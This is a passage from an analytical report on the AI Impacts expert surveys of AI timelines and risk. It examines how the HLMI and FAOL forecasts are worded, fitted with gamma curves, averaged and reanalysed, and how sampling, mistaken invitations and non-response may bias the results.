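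AI Impacts could also use the random assignment of example tasks to check whether people judge "every task" by the examples in front of them. If people saw their four tasks before forecasting HLMI, some would have just considered laundry folding and others the Millennium Prize problems. Later HLMI dates in the second group would show that the examples influence the forecast. In 2023 the HLMI group went straight to the main question, so AI Impacts would have to put the tasks first for part of the group.

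The FAOL answers allow a similar check without a new survey. If respondents' FAOL dates usually match their dates for the last occupation they named, they are probably basing FAOL on that one job. If their FAOL dates are much later, they must have something else in mind, such as adoption. Asking half the respondents about FAOL before the specific occupations would then show how much the order matters.

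Nobody appears to have published the results of any of these checks.

### Keeping the wording

AI Impacts has been open about the gap, though it took a while to report it for 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), the post that announced the first results of that wave, warned that its HLMI date was "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers, which had been strikingly later in 2016. On its results page, AI Impacts explained that it hadn't yet analysed those answers, so the HLMI figure was likely to be low compared with an overall estimate. Grace had found a 17-year difference between the two question formats in the new HLMI data (29 years and 46 years), but hadn't yet checked what she called "the bigger framing effect".

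That effect was 104 years, the largest in any wave. The January 2024 preprint included the FAOL date from the 2022 survey, and its abstract gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates from the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues kept the two questions separate instead of merging them, which would have given a single date somewhere in between. Many press reports have quoted only the HLMI date, even though the abstract gave both.

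AI Impacts left the two definitions unchanged, along with most of the other questions, so that people could compare the waves. If it had rewritten the HLMI definition in 2023, nobody could have said how much of the 13-year fall was due to ChatGPT and how much to the new wording. This problem arose with the 2019 survey, in which Zhang and colleagues used an easier definition and got almost the same date as in 2016. That could mean that opinion hadn't changed, or that a change in opinion had offset the effect of the easier definition.

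This is a good reason to keep the old questions, but AI Impacts can also add new ones, as it did in 2022. Grace thought in retrospect that the question about "extremely bad" outcomes was ambiguous, so she added two questions explicitly about human extinction and kept the original. AI Impacts could likewise clarify "task" by giving a small group of respondents a version of the HLMI question that defines tasks to include whole occupations.

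If 300 of the 1,714 people who gave usable HLMI forecasts in 2023 had seen the new version instead, the confidence interval around the original HLMI date would have been only about 10% wider, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A group of 300 couldn't have measured a difference of two or three years, but it should have been enough to show whether most of a 69-year gap disappears.

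Without such a test, the surveys are more useful for tracking changes in opinion than for determining when researchers expect machines to be able to replace people at work. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and the shift is hard to dismiss because the wording stayed the same. But someone planning for the education of today's children would draw very different conclusions from 2042 and from 2098, and little in the survey helps them choose between the two. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 wave still consider the reason for the gap unclear, and say that differences in the definitions and in how the questions are asked may contribute.

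## How are the answers combined into one date, and how much does the method matter?

The dates 2047 and 2116 come from combining hundreds of sets of answers into one curve for HLMI and another for FAOL. In December 2024, AI Impacts reported the results of trying many other methods on the same data. Most barely changed the 50% dates, but merging the HLMI and FAOL answers produced a single date of 2073.

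### From three points to one date

Grace and colleagues described the procedure in their paper on the first wave and used it again for 2022 and 2023. To each respondent's three points they fit a curve from the gamma family, which statisticians often use for waiting times:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here t is the number of years after the survey and F(t) is the probability that HLMI exists by then. If the shape, k, is 1, the curve climbs fastest at the start, while a larger k keeps it low for a while before it climbs. Doubling the scale, θ, doubles the number of years the curve takes to reach any given probability. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1.

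The software picks the k and θ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

In this sum, pᵢ is the respondent's probability for year tᵢ, and i runs over her three points.

The analysts then average everyone's F(t) year by year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

They also calculate a 95% confidence interval around the average by bootstrapping. They take a new random sample from the real respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average curve. For the first wave they did this 10,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

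### Two researchers, 20 years and 200 years

Suppose only two people answer, both in the fixed-probabilities format. One gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 66. The other gives 30, 200 and 664 years for the same probabilities. Gamma curves with k = 1 fit both sets of answers almost perfectly, and the formula then simplifies to F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years the person gave for a 50% chance.

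| Years from now | First researcher | Second researcher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 52 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The averaged curve gives a date 52 years away. The median of the two answers, which is their midpoint, is 110 years away.

The averaged date is earlier than the midpoint because the first researcher's probability keeps rising after year 20, which offsets the second's low one. The second researcher can also delay the result only so much, because her probability in any year can't go below zero. If she said 2,000 years instead of 200, the averaged date would move from 52 years to 98, while the midpoint would move from 110 to 1,010.

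If a third researcher has the same shape of curve and a 50% date of 100 years, the median date is 100 years, and the averaged curve reaches 50% after 69 years. The median doesn't change if the 200-year date becomes 2,000 years, because 100 is still the middle value.

Both dates are legitimate summaries, but they mean different things. The median is the year by which the middle researcher thinks HLMI is as likely as not. The average is useful to someone who has no idea which researcher to believe and gives each of them equal weight. Readers often confuse the two. For example, Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a "median estimate", although it comes from a mean of the researchers' curves.

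### What goes wrong in the fitting

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report published by AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) checked how far the curves missed respondents' answers. The typical fit was acceptable, but he judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

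Least squares makes this kind of error more likely. Putting the curve at 100% where a respondent said 90% adds only 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, while missing her 50% point by 30 percentage points would add 0.09. The software therefore sacrifices the fit at the outer points first. In the bad fits that Adamczewski displays, the curve always misses the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% one. This probably reduces the effect of bad fits on the headline date, which depends heavily on where people put their 50%.

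The gamma curve also assumes that the event will eventually happen. A researcher might give HLMI a 30% chance within 10 years, 45% within 20 and 50% within 40. Her answers seem to be levelling off, perhaps because she thinks HLMI will either come soon or prove impossible. But a gamma curve always rises towards 100%, so the one fitted to her answers implies that HLMI is almost certain to arrive by some later date.

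Grace and colleagues entered answers of "never" as 100,000,000 years and report that the results were insensitive to the exact number. When the analysts average probabilities, a person who answers "never" counts as about 0% in every year that matters. Averaging the years themselves would not give a usable date, because a few such answers can dominate the mean. In the fixed-probabilities group, the mean number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, which is what four entries of 100,000,000 among 875 people would produce on their own.

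### How far the answers reach

Respondents in the fixed-years format gave probabilities for HLMI up to 40 years ahead and for FAOL up to 50. The limit causes little trouble for the HLMI date because the mean probability passes 50% within those 40 years. Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show a mean of 35% for year 20 and 55% for year 40.

For FAOL, the mean probability for year 50, which is 2073, was only 25%, and the median was 10%. After 2073, the fixed-years half of the sample contributes only extrapolation to the FAOL curve. The other half gave later dates, with a median of 70 years until a 50% chance and 100 years until a 90% chance, so the combined curve after 2073 is still partly based on actual answers.

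At least 15% of the fixed-years group put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at zero, so they must also have answered zero for the two earlier years. Countless gamma curves fit three zeros perfectly. One might start to climb in year 60 and another in year 6,000, and there is no basis in the answers for choosing between them. These people make up at least 7% of the whole FAOL sample. If all their curves rose before 2116 instead of after it, the average in that year would be about 7 percentage points higher. The FAOL curve rises by roughly half a percentage point a year on its way to 50%, so the arbitrary choice of curve could move the 50% date by nearly 15 years.

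Later points on the curve are even less meaningful. When Adamczewski reran the old method, the FAOL curve reached 80% in 2843. (His rerun put the 50% date at 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116, and he does not explain the difference.)

### What the 2024 reanalysis changed

Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the survey paper, announced Adamczewski's report on AI Impacts' blog on 16 December 2024. In the post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he credited the report with "several improvements over the earlier analysis". Neither he nor Adamczewski presents the work as a reply to outside critics.

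Adamczewski makes four changes to the earlier analysis. He rates how much each one matters and how confident he is that it's an improvement.

| Choice | Earlier analysis | Adamczewski's choice | Impact | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve for each person | Gamma | Flexible curve through all three points | Minimal | High |
| Combining the curves | Mean | Median | High | Very low |
| HLMI and FAOL | Separate | Merged, with equal weight | High | Moderate |
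| Showing disagreement | A random selection of individual curves | A band covering the middle half | High | Very high |

The poor gamma fits made almost no difference to the combined result. He first replaced squared error with log loss, which heavily penalises a curve for giving a probability near 0 or 1 when the respondent didn't. This repaired the worst individual fits but hardly moved the combined curve. He then tried other standard families, including the Weibull distribution, and flexible curves that match all three answers exactly. None had a dramatic effect. He suggests this may be because most gamma fits were already decent, but says he still doesn't fully understand it.

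His tests are good evidence against the objection that AI Impacts' dates are an artefact of the gamma curve. They are less informative about the other two weaknesses. Every family he tried assumes that the event will eventually happen, so the tests never relax that assumption. A simple way to relax it would be to multiply each person's curve by a ceiling, such as 60%, and let the software estimate the ceiling too. Three numbers would then have to be estimated from each person's three answers, and for many respondents the estimates would be poor, but the exercise would show how much the later dates depend on assuming that everyone expects HLMI or FAOL eventually.

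AI Impacts published this defence of its own method, so it matters whether outsiders can check it. The data and code are open, and the code includes automated tests. Adamczewski says that the earlier analysis used notebooks whose cells someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order, and that the new code makes the results reproducible for the first time. Outsiders can fully inspect the comparisons among the standard families, but not the flexible curves, which Adamczewski developed and sells access to, because their full mathematics is proprietary. They can still repeat his calculation, because he has stored the fitted curves alongside the code.

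### Averaging the curves or taking the median

Switching from the mean to the median changes the early and late dates in the forecast much more than the middle ones. In every case Adamczewski plots, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. The median therefore gives a later date for a 20% chance and an earlier date for an 80% chance, which makes the researchers as a group look more certain.

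In the FAOL answers, the mean is well above the median for 2040 and 2060 because most people's curves give a very low probability and a minority give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities cluster near 0% and near 100%. For 2500, most of the curves are close to 100%, but a group of sceptics' low probabilities still keep the mean far below the median.

A drawback of the median is that a few people can change it greatly when opinion splits like this. If 49% of the curves are near 100% and the rest are near 0%, the median is near 0%. If a few more people moved from the low group to the high group, the median could rise most of the way to 100%, while the mean would rise by only a few points.

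Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He doesn't claim that it is more accurate, and he calls the mean a reasonable option.

He also considered the geometric mean of odds, a method that many forecasters recommend and that gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The method fails on the survey data because many curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single zero can make the whole result zero.

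To get round this, he treated every probability below 10% as 10% and every probability above 90% as 90%. The ordinary mean then roughly matched the geometric version. He finds it odd that the ordinary mean would imply such caps, since the fixed-probabilities format asks for dates at exactly 10% and 90%. But a respondent who types 0% may only mean "very unlikely", so there is also a case for not taking extreme answers literally.

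### How 2073 comes about

Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and merged the answers before taking the median. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers, using some more than once, to give the two questions equal weight. The table compares the result with his rerun of the old method.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
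|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, old method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, old method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the HLMI and FAOL questions. Adamczewski notes that his method and the old one give very similar 50% dates when he keeps the questions separate. Merging also produces a similar shift without any change to the averaging. With straight lines drawn between the old method's dates in the table, an equal mix of the HLMI and FAOL curves would reach 50% in about 2080.

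The combined date also depends on how the two wordings are weighted. If every respondent counted once, HLMI would supply 69% of the answers, and the same rough calculation would give about 2068, some 12 years earlier than with equal weights. Equal weights are a natural choice for someone with no reason to prefer either wording, but nothing in the data requires them.

The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the forecast for either question does under the old method. Averaging the two curves could not produce this date, because both are below 80% before 2110. The early date comes instead from using the median, a choice in which Adamczewski has very low confidence. He still recommends summarising the survey as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

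His main argument for merging is that people will repeat one number whatever the researchers do, and if the paper offers two, they can pick the one they like. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He adds that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers despite the large difference between them, so it can't object in principle to merging answers to different wordings.

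The two cases differ, though, because some researchers may really think that HLMI will come long before FAOL. For them, 2073 isn't a forecast of anything. It falls 26 years after the HLMI date and more than 35 years before the FAOL date, and someone who sees only the combined date wouldn't know how far apart the two answers were. Adamczewski accepts that the separate results should stay available, and his preferred summary doesn't use the 50% date.

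Whether the new figures seem late or early depends on what the reader had heard before. An Effective Altruism Forum post about them is titled *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*. That is fair as a comment on the usual practice of quoting only HLMI. But the researchers' answers had not changed, and the combined date is decades earlier than the FAOL date of 2116.

### Showing the disagreement

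A reader glancing at AI Impacts' charts could easily mistake the confidence interval for the range of expert opinion. Grace and colleagues do warn in the caption of their 2023 chart that the interval narrowed because the sample grew, not because respondents came to agree. They show the disagreement by drawing a random selection of individual curves behind the average.

Adamczewski replaces the interval with a shaded band between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the individual curves. In his merged forecast, the middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. For 2103, the range was 25% to 100%. He uses the middle half because a band containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole chart.

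This is the most useful of his changes, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of gamma curves or medians. Some of the band's width reflects real differences between researchers, and some exists because they answered differently worded questions. Adamczewski acknowledges this, and says that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. Separate bands for each wording and format would show how much disagreement remains among people who answered the same question.

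### Whether AI Impacts adopted the new methods

The journal version of the survey paper appeared in October 2025, ten months after the reanalysis, and uses none of Adamczewski's four changes. Grace and colleagues still fit gamma curves, average them and report 2047 and 2116 separately. Their charts still show a confidence interval and a random selection of individual forecasts, and their reference list doesn't include his report. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which is a good reason not to change the main calculation after seeing the data, but they could still have added the alternative results in an appendix.

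It is less clear which method AI Impacts used for the 2024 wave. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future surveys, but the code can also run the old method, so AI Impacts could have used it without adopting the median or the flexible curves. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) doesn't describe how the analysts fitted or averaged the curves. It reports separate dates for HLMI and FAOL, so AI Impacts has not replaced them with a combined one. The two methods give nearly the same 50% dates, so the uncertainty matters little there, but it would matter a great deal for anyone comparing the 20% or 80% dates of 2024 with those of earlier waves.

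## Are the right researchers invited?

The curves can only reflect the views of people AI Impacts invited, however it averages them. It chooses a few publication venues and writes to the people who published there in the previous year.

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from 2022 publications at six venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, or 92%, in those papers, other AI publications and elsewhere. Allowing for bounced emails, they had a working address for about 85% of the authors.

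This rule prevents AI Impacts from tilting the results by choosing individuals, and an outsider could rebuild most of the list from published papers. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts contrasts the rule with "less transparent judgments of expertise" and with surveys that researchers pass on to one another. The choice of venues is still a judgment, which Grace defends by saying that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are widely regarded as the top machine learning conferences and JMLR as the top journal, and that AAAI and IJCAI are often ranked slightly lower but cover more of AI.

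A doctoral student who ran the experiments for one paper gets the same invitation as the head of the laboratory, and their answers get the same weight. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their main area for five years or less. AI Impacts did not invite famous researchers who published nothing at the six venues in 2022, or engineers who build AI systems but don't write papers.

The list also leaves out people who publish only at specialist conferences on language, vision or robotics, which are large fields. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, had a target population of 6,323 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, though some of them probably publish at NeurIPS or ICLR too.

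### From two venues to six

AI Impacts drew on NeurIPS and ICML alone until 2023, when it added the other four venues, apparently in response to criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Grace and her colleagues said they had worked hard to address complaints about earlier waves, especially that too few people had answered to represent the field. It says the team contacted more people and added conferences to raise the number of respondents.

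Grace and colleagues don't give this motive in their paper, and Grace doesn't accept that the earlier sample was small. She calls the 738 respondents of 2022 "also pretty large" in the *FAQ*, so she seems to have acted on the complaint without agreeing with it.

The new venues explain only part of the growth. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors, because it split the addresses evenly with another survey. In 2023 it wrote to all the authors it could reach. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, so those two conferences would have accounted for roughly 1,600 respondents, more than twice the 2022 total.

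AI Impacts randomly chose which half of the researchers to invite in 2022, so leaving out the other half made the results noisier but didn't bias them. Going from 738 respondents to 2,778 roughly halves this noise.

A sample is more representative when its mix of people better matches the whole group, so inviting more people of the same kind doesn't make it more representative. Suppose a fifth of the field is missing from the invitation list. If the researchers on the list expect HLMI in 24 years on average and the missing ones expect it in 4, the average for the whole field is 20 years. The survey will be off by about 4 years whether 700 or 7,000 people on the list answer.

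### Whether the new venues moved the dates

The expansion made it harder to compare the waves. The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the same period in which AI Impacts added four venues. If researchers who published at those venues already expected HLMI sooner than the others did, the date could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

Grace and colleagues checked this by splitting the people who opened the 2023 survey into two groups. The first was the 1,895 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 529 of whom had also published at an added venue. The second was the 1,375 who had published only at the added venues.

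The groups' 50% dates were three months apart for HLMI and 6.3 years apart for FAOL. Grace and colleagues also compared the groups' dates for 32 tasks and four occupations, and only two of those gaps were longer than seven months: 4.5 years for beating professional testers at all Atari games, and 1.3 years for telephone banking.

They don't say which group gave the later dates. But even if every gap exaggerated the fall, a quarter of a year is tiny next to 13 years, and 6.3 years is about an eighth of the 48-year fall in the FAOL date. The change of venues therefore can't explain much of either fall.

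This defence relies on AI Impacts' own analysis, which gives no margins of error for the gaps. The 6.3-year gap could easily be due to chance, since far fewer people forecast FAOL than HLMI and the dates they gave were much later.

The check also can't show that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2022 resembled those in 2021, since conferences take in newcomers every year. But ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain so large a shift. If a third of the authors were new and nobody else had changed their mind, the newcomers would have had to expect HLMI about 39 years sooner than the people they replaced, when the date forecast in 2022 was itself less than 40 years away.

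The close agreement suggests that the choice of technical AI venues makes little difference to the forecast dates. It also means the expansion mostly added people who thought like those already on the list. People who work outside technical AI research, or who no longer publish, may think differently.

### The ethics venues

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts was still leaving out conferences that deal explicitly with ethics. She named FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). "These are the 'top AI venues' for AI and ethics," she said.

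Her objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Studying fairness doesn't obviously help anyone predict when robots will fold laundry, but the survey also asks about harms such as inequality and biased systems, which some researchers at FAccT and AIES study full time.

Adding ethics authors to the pool would hardly change the results. In 2023, 71% of respondents thought AI-driven inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. If ethics authors made up 5% of respondents and all of them agreed, the figure would rise to about 72%. AI Impacts would learn more by reporting their answers separately, next to those of the technical authors.

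Some ethics researchers are already on the list because they also publish at the six venues. Mitchell was invited in 2023 but didn't take part. AI Impacts used the same six venues in 2024, and Grace doesn't discuss the ethics conferences in the *FAQ*.

Extending the existing rule to FAccT and AIES would probably work better than finding ethics researchers through personal contacts. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and ethics researchers, recruited people who attended meetings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and people in its authors' professional networks. Its authors acknowledge that the sample leaned towards Western, wealthy countries and included too few industry researchers given their influence.

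### Frontier company staff

According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 wave also think it probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, because these companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. This gap seems more serious for forecasts of HLMI than the missing ethicists, since company staff may know about unreleased models and planned work that outsiders can't see.

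Companies' withdrawal from the sampled venues also complicates the comparison between waves, because AI Impacts can keep the same venues and still sample a different population. If company staff expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, their gradual disappearance from the sample would make the recent shift towards earlier forecasts look smaller than it is.

There is little evidence on how far the views of researchers at frontier AI companies differ from those of other researchers. Portfolio mentions the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate survey whose median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. But leaders may not think like their staff, and having products to sell may influence their forecasts. In the 2023 ESPAI, industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability, 5%, to an extremely bad outcome. This is only weak evidence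 that researchers at frontier companies share the views of others, because "industry" includes many companies that don't build frontier models.

Choosing experts individually doesn't necessarily bring in more people from frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. It lists the type of employer for 227 participants, nine of whom worked at a frontier company.

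Interviews reach company staff more directly, but they don't provide a representative sample. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed 22 interviews in 2026 and has released 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented.

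AI Impacts could instead take names from the technical reports that companies release with new models, some of which list hundreds of contributors. Many of those people might not reply, or might not be allowed to. But AI Impacts would then know how many it had tried to reach, and could report their answers separately.

### What a paper qualifies someone to judge

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. A paper on training methods is good evidence that its author can judge how soon a machine will fine-tune a language model by itself, but much weaker evidence that she can judge when machines will replace surgeons.

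Respondents most often picked computing and mathematics as the last work machines would take over. They may have been right, but they may also have known the difficulties of their own jobs and underestimated those of other people's. A political scientist could well be a better guide than a typical ICML author to how a government might use AI against its opponents. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

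Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has less reason to make a career in AI. Those who choose the field may therefore expect human-level AI too soon, and inviting more AI authors wouldn't correct this.

But choosing specialists in the social questions also introduces a selection effect. Participants in the Delphi study needed at least two years of work on AI risk or three substantial publications, and 99% met the first condition. They probably know far more about those risks than the average ESPAI respondent. They are also unlikely to include many people who consider the risks trivial, since few such people would spend two years working on them.

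Whether the author list is the right one therefore depends on what a reader wants to learn. Grace told Scientific American that people are interested in what AI researchers think, and the list works well for that, though it misses researchers who don't publish. On what will happen to jobs or governments, AI authors are only one of several groups worth asking, which also include economists and political scientists.

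### The mistaken invitations of 2024

Some invitations in the 2024 wave went to people who shouldn't have received them. The survey received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 were analysed. If the whole difference comes from removing these people, 472 respondents, or 23%, were invited by mistake.

Portfolio doesn't give the cause, and exclusion is the only remedy it mentions. The search for addresses may sometimes have found a different person with the same name, or AI Impacts may have used a faulty list of authors. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts says that its way of finding addresses has varied slightly from wave to wave, but it doesn't mention a mistake.

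AI Impacts was right to exclude these respondents if they hadn't published at the six venues. But if their invitations were meant for other people, the authors who should have been invited are still missing from the survey. If those authors are missing at random, the main effect is a loss of precision, with confidence intervals about 14% wider for 1,580 respondents than for 2,052.

If the mix-ups mostly affected people with common names, they could also have biased the results, because some countries would have lost more authors than others. Forecasts still differed by region in 2023, when respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

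The mistake also makes the 10% response rate hard to interpret. If the wrongly invited people were as likely to respond as everyone else, about 4,600 of the 19,874 invitations went to the wrong people, and the response rate among the right people was still about 10%. If they were half as likely to respond, which is plausible for people with less connection to the subject, about 7,400 invitations went to the wrong people, and the response rate among the right people was nearly 13%.

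AI Impacts could say who gave the 472 responses it discarded and compare their forecasts with those in the 1,580 it kept. If these people worked in other fields but gave similar dates, that would suggest that the boundary of the list matters less than its critics think.

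## Do the people who answer differ from those who do not?

About 85% of the researchers with a working email address did not answer any questions in the 2023 survey. Its results represent the field only if those researchers hold views similar to those of the 15% who did.

In January 2024, AI Impacts announced its 2023 survey results on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter called lilly, who had also conducted surveys, objected that the many AI researchers who aren't very worried about the risks of AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. Lilly thought this bias especially likely because the subject is so loaded, and wasn't reassured that other expert surveys also get few replies, since many of those may not be worth much either. Still, lilly had cited earlier results and admitted to wanting to believe the new ones.

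Busy people may be missing too. Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects that the people who do answer get less email, and so are more junior, or are "keen to have their voices heard". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions but declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. His case shows that people sometimes decline because of their opinions, but not how often.

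### What a 15% response rate allows

Suppose 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 2023 results were similar, ranging from 38% to 51% depending on the question. The true share among all invited researchers would be 6% if no nonrespondents held that view and 91% if all of them did. The response rate alone is therefore compatible with a wide range of true shares, but it doesn't prove that the results are biased.

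What matters is how much more likely concerned researchers are to reply. Call that ratio *k*. Out of 100 respondents, 40 are concerned and 60 are not. If concerned people reply *k* times as often, each concerned respondent represents only 1/*k* as many people on the invitation list as an unconcerned respondent does. The true share is then

(0.4/*k*) / (0.4/*k* + 0.6)

The table also applies the formula to a lower threshold, a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least that chance. In each column, *k* compares people at or above that column's threshold with people below it.

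| *k* | True share giving at least 10%, if 40% of respondents do | True share giving at least 5%, if 58% of respondents do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 18% | 32% |

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If *unconcerned* researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply as concerned ones, the true share in the first column would be 50%.

The second column matters for the 5% median, the number that newspapers quote most. The median would fall below 5% if fewer than half of researchers gave 5% or more, and a *k* of about 1.4 would be enough for that. How far it would fall depends on how many people gave 1%, 2% or 3%. Grace and colleagues report that the median for the same outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. It may have been lower because different people answered, or because that survey's easier definition of human-level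 AI made the outcome seem less drastic.

### The argument over a threefold difference

Another commenter on the forum asked lilly how large the bias might be, and tried a *k* of 3. The commenter roughly estimated that this would cut 40% to 20% (the formula gives 18%). The commenter agreed that this would be a significant revision, but thought a *k* of 3 was implausibly large and would have been surprised even by 2.

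One reason was that the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, so it isn't obvious how people's views on risk would affect their decision to open the survey. Another was that the largest differences in response between demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were only about 1.5-fold. The commenter also mentioned what statisticians call the "piranha problem", the difficulty of having many large effects at once. If one loosely related opinion could double someone's chance of replying, dozens of other opinions and circumstances should be able to do the same, and they can't all have such large effects. The commenter guessed that the true share lies between 30% and 50%, the range the formula gives for a *k* of 1.5 in either direction.

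With 15% replying overall, a *k* of 3 means that 33% of concerned researchers replied and 11% of the others did. A *k* of 2 means response rates of 24% and 12%, which doesn't sound absurd.

Concern about AI could also make researchers more likely to reply, because people tend to answer surveys on subjects that interest them. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. An invitation about the future of AI could be more likely to draw replies from the first group.

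But this indirect route produces only a weak bias. Suppose a quarter of researchers have thought a lot about the subject and are twice as likely to reply as the rest. If half of this group is concerned, compared with 35% of the others, the true share of concerned researchers is 39%, and the survey would find 41%. *k* is only about 1.1, even though interest doubles the response rate. For *k* to reach 2 or 3, researchers would have to decide whether to reply largely based on their views about risk, so they would have to know or guess that the survey asks about it.

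Lilly replied that a response rate below about 70% generally raises concerns about non-response bias, and that leading medical journals want more than 60% before publishing a survey. No wave of the ESPAI comes close to either figure. Such thresholds are a sensible precaution for a journal, but they don't provide an estimate of *k*. Lilly also mentioned a computer science professor who thought the results didn't match colleagues' views, while the other commenter found that they matched academic opinion. These impressions come from far fewer people than the survey does, and nobody chose those people at random.

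### Where the researchers went

Grace and colleagues give enough figures to work out when people left in 2023.

| What the researcher did | Number | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the survey | 15,189 | 82% |
| Opened it but answered nothing | 492 | 3% |
| Answered something but didn't finish | 128 | 1% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14% |

AI Impacts relies heavily on the fact that few respondents dropped out. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so people can't have been leaving in large numbers when they saw the questions about extinction. Its *FAQ* works out a worst case in which the least concerned 5% left before the end and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the direct question about extinction. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%, and this settles the question of drop-out for 2023.

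AI Impacts' defence uses only the 2023 completion rate, so it doesn't rule out bias from drop-out in the 2022 survey. Only 536 of that survey's 738 respondents (73%) finished, and Grace and colleagues don't explain why so many more people left than in 2023. The question about long-run outcomes had 559 answers, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If the other 179 respondents would all have given a lower chance, the figure for all 738 would be 36%, though there is no evidence that they would have. The share giving at least 10% fell to 38% in 2023, when almost everyone finished. That could be because drop-out had inflated the 2022 figure, or because researchers changed their minds.

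In the 2023 survey, more people looked at the survey and left without answering (492) than stopped partway (128). AI Impacts considers the 492 unimportant because they could see only three pages before having to give an answer, and only the third page mentions extinction. Many had probably left by then. Still, under the worst-case assumption that all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%.

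AI Impacts also argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, more participants would have quit when they saw those questions. This is less convincing, because someone on the third page has already spent a few minutes on the survey and stands to receive $50, while someone who hasn't opened the email loses nothing by deleting it.

### What the invitation gave away

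The 15,189 people who never opened the survey could judge it only by the emails and what they already knew. Lilly agreed that AI Impacts was right to keep the description vague. But the emails also named some of the researchers, gave their affiliations (AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn) and linked to earlier waves of the survey.

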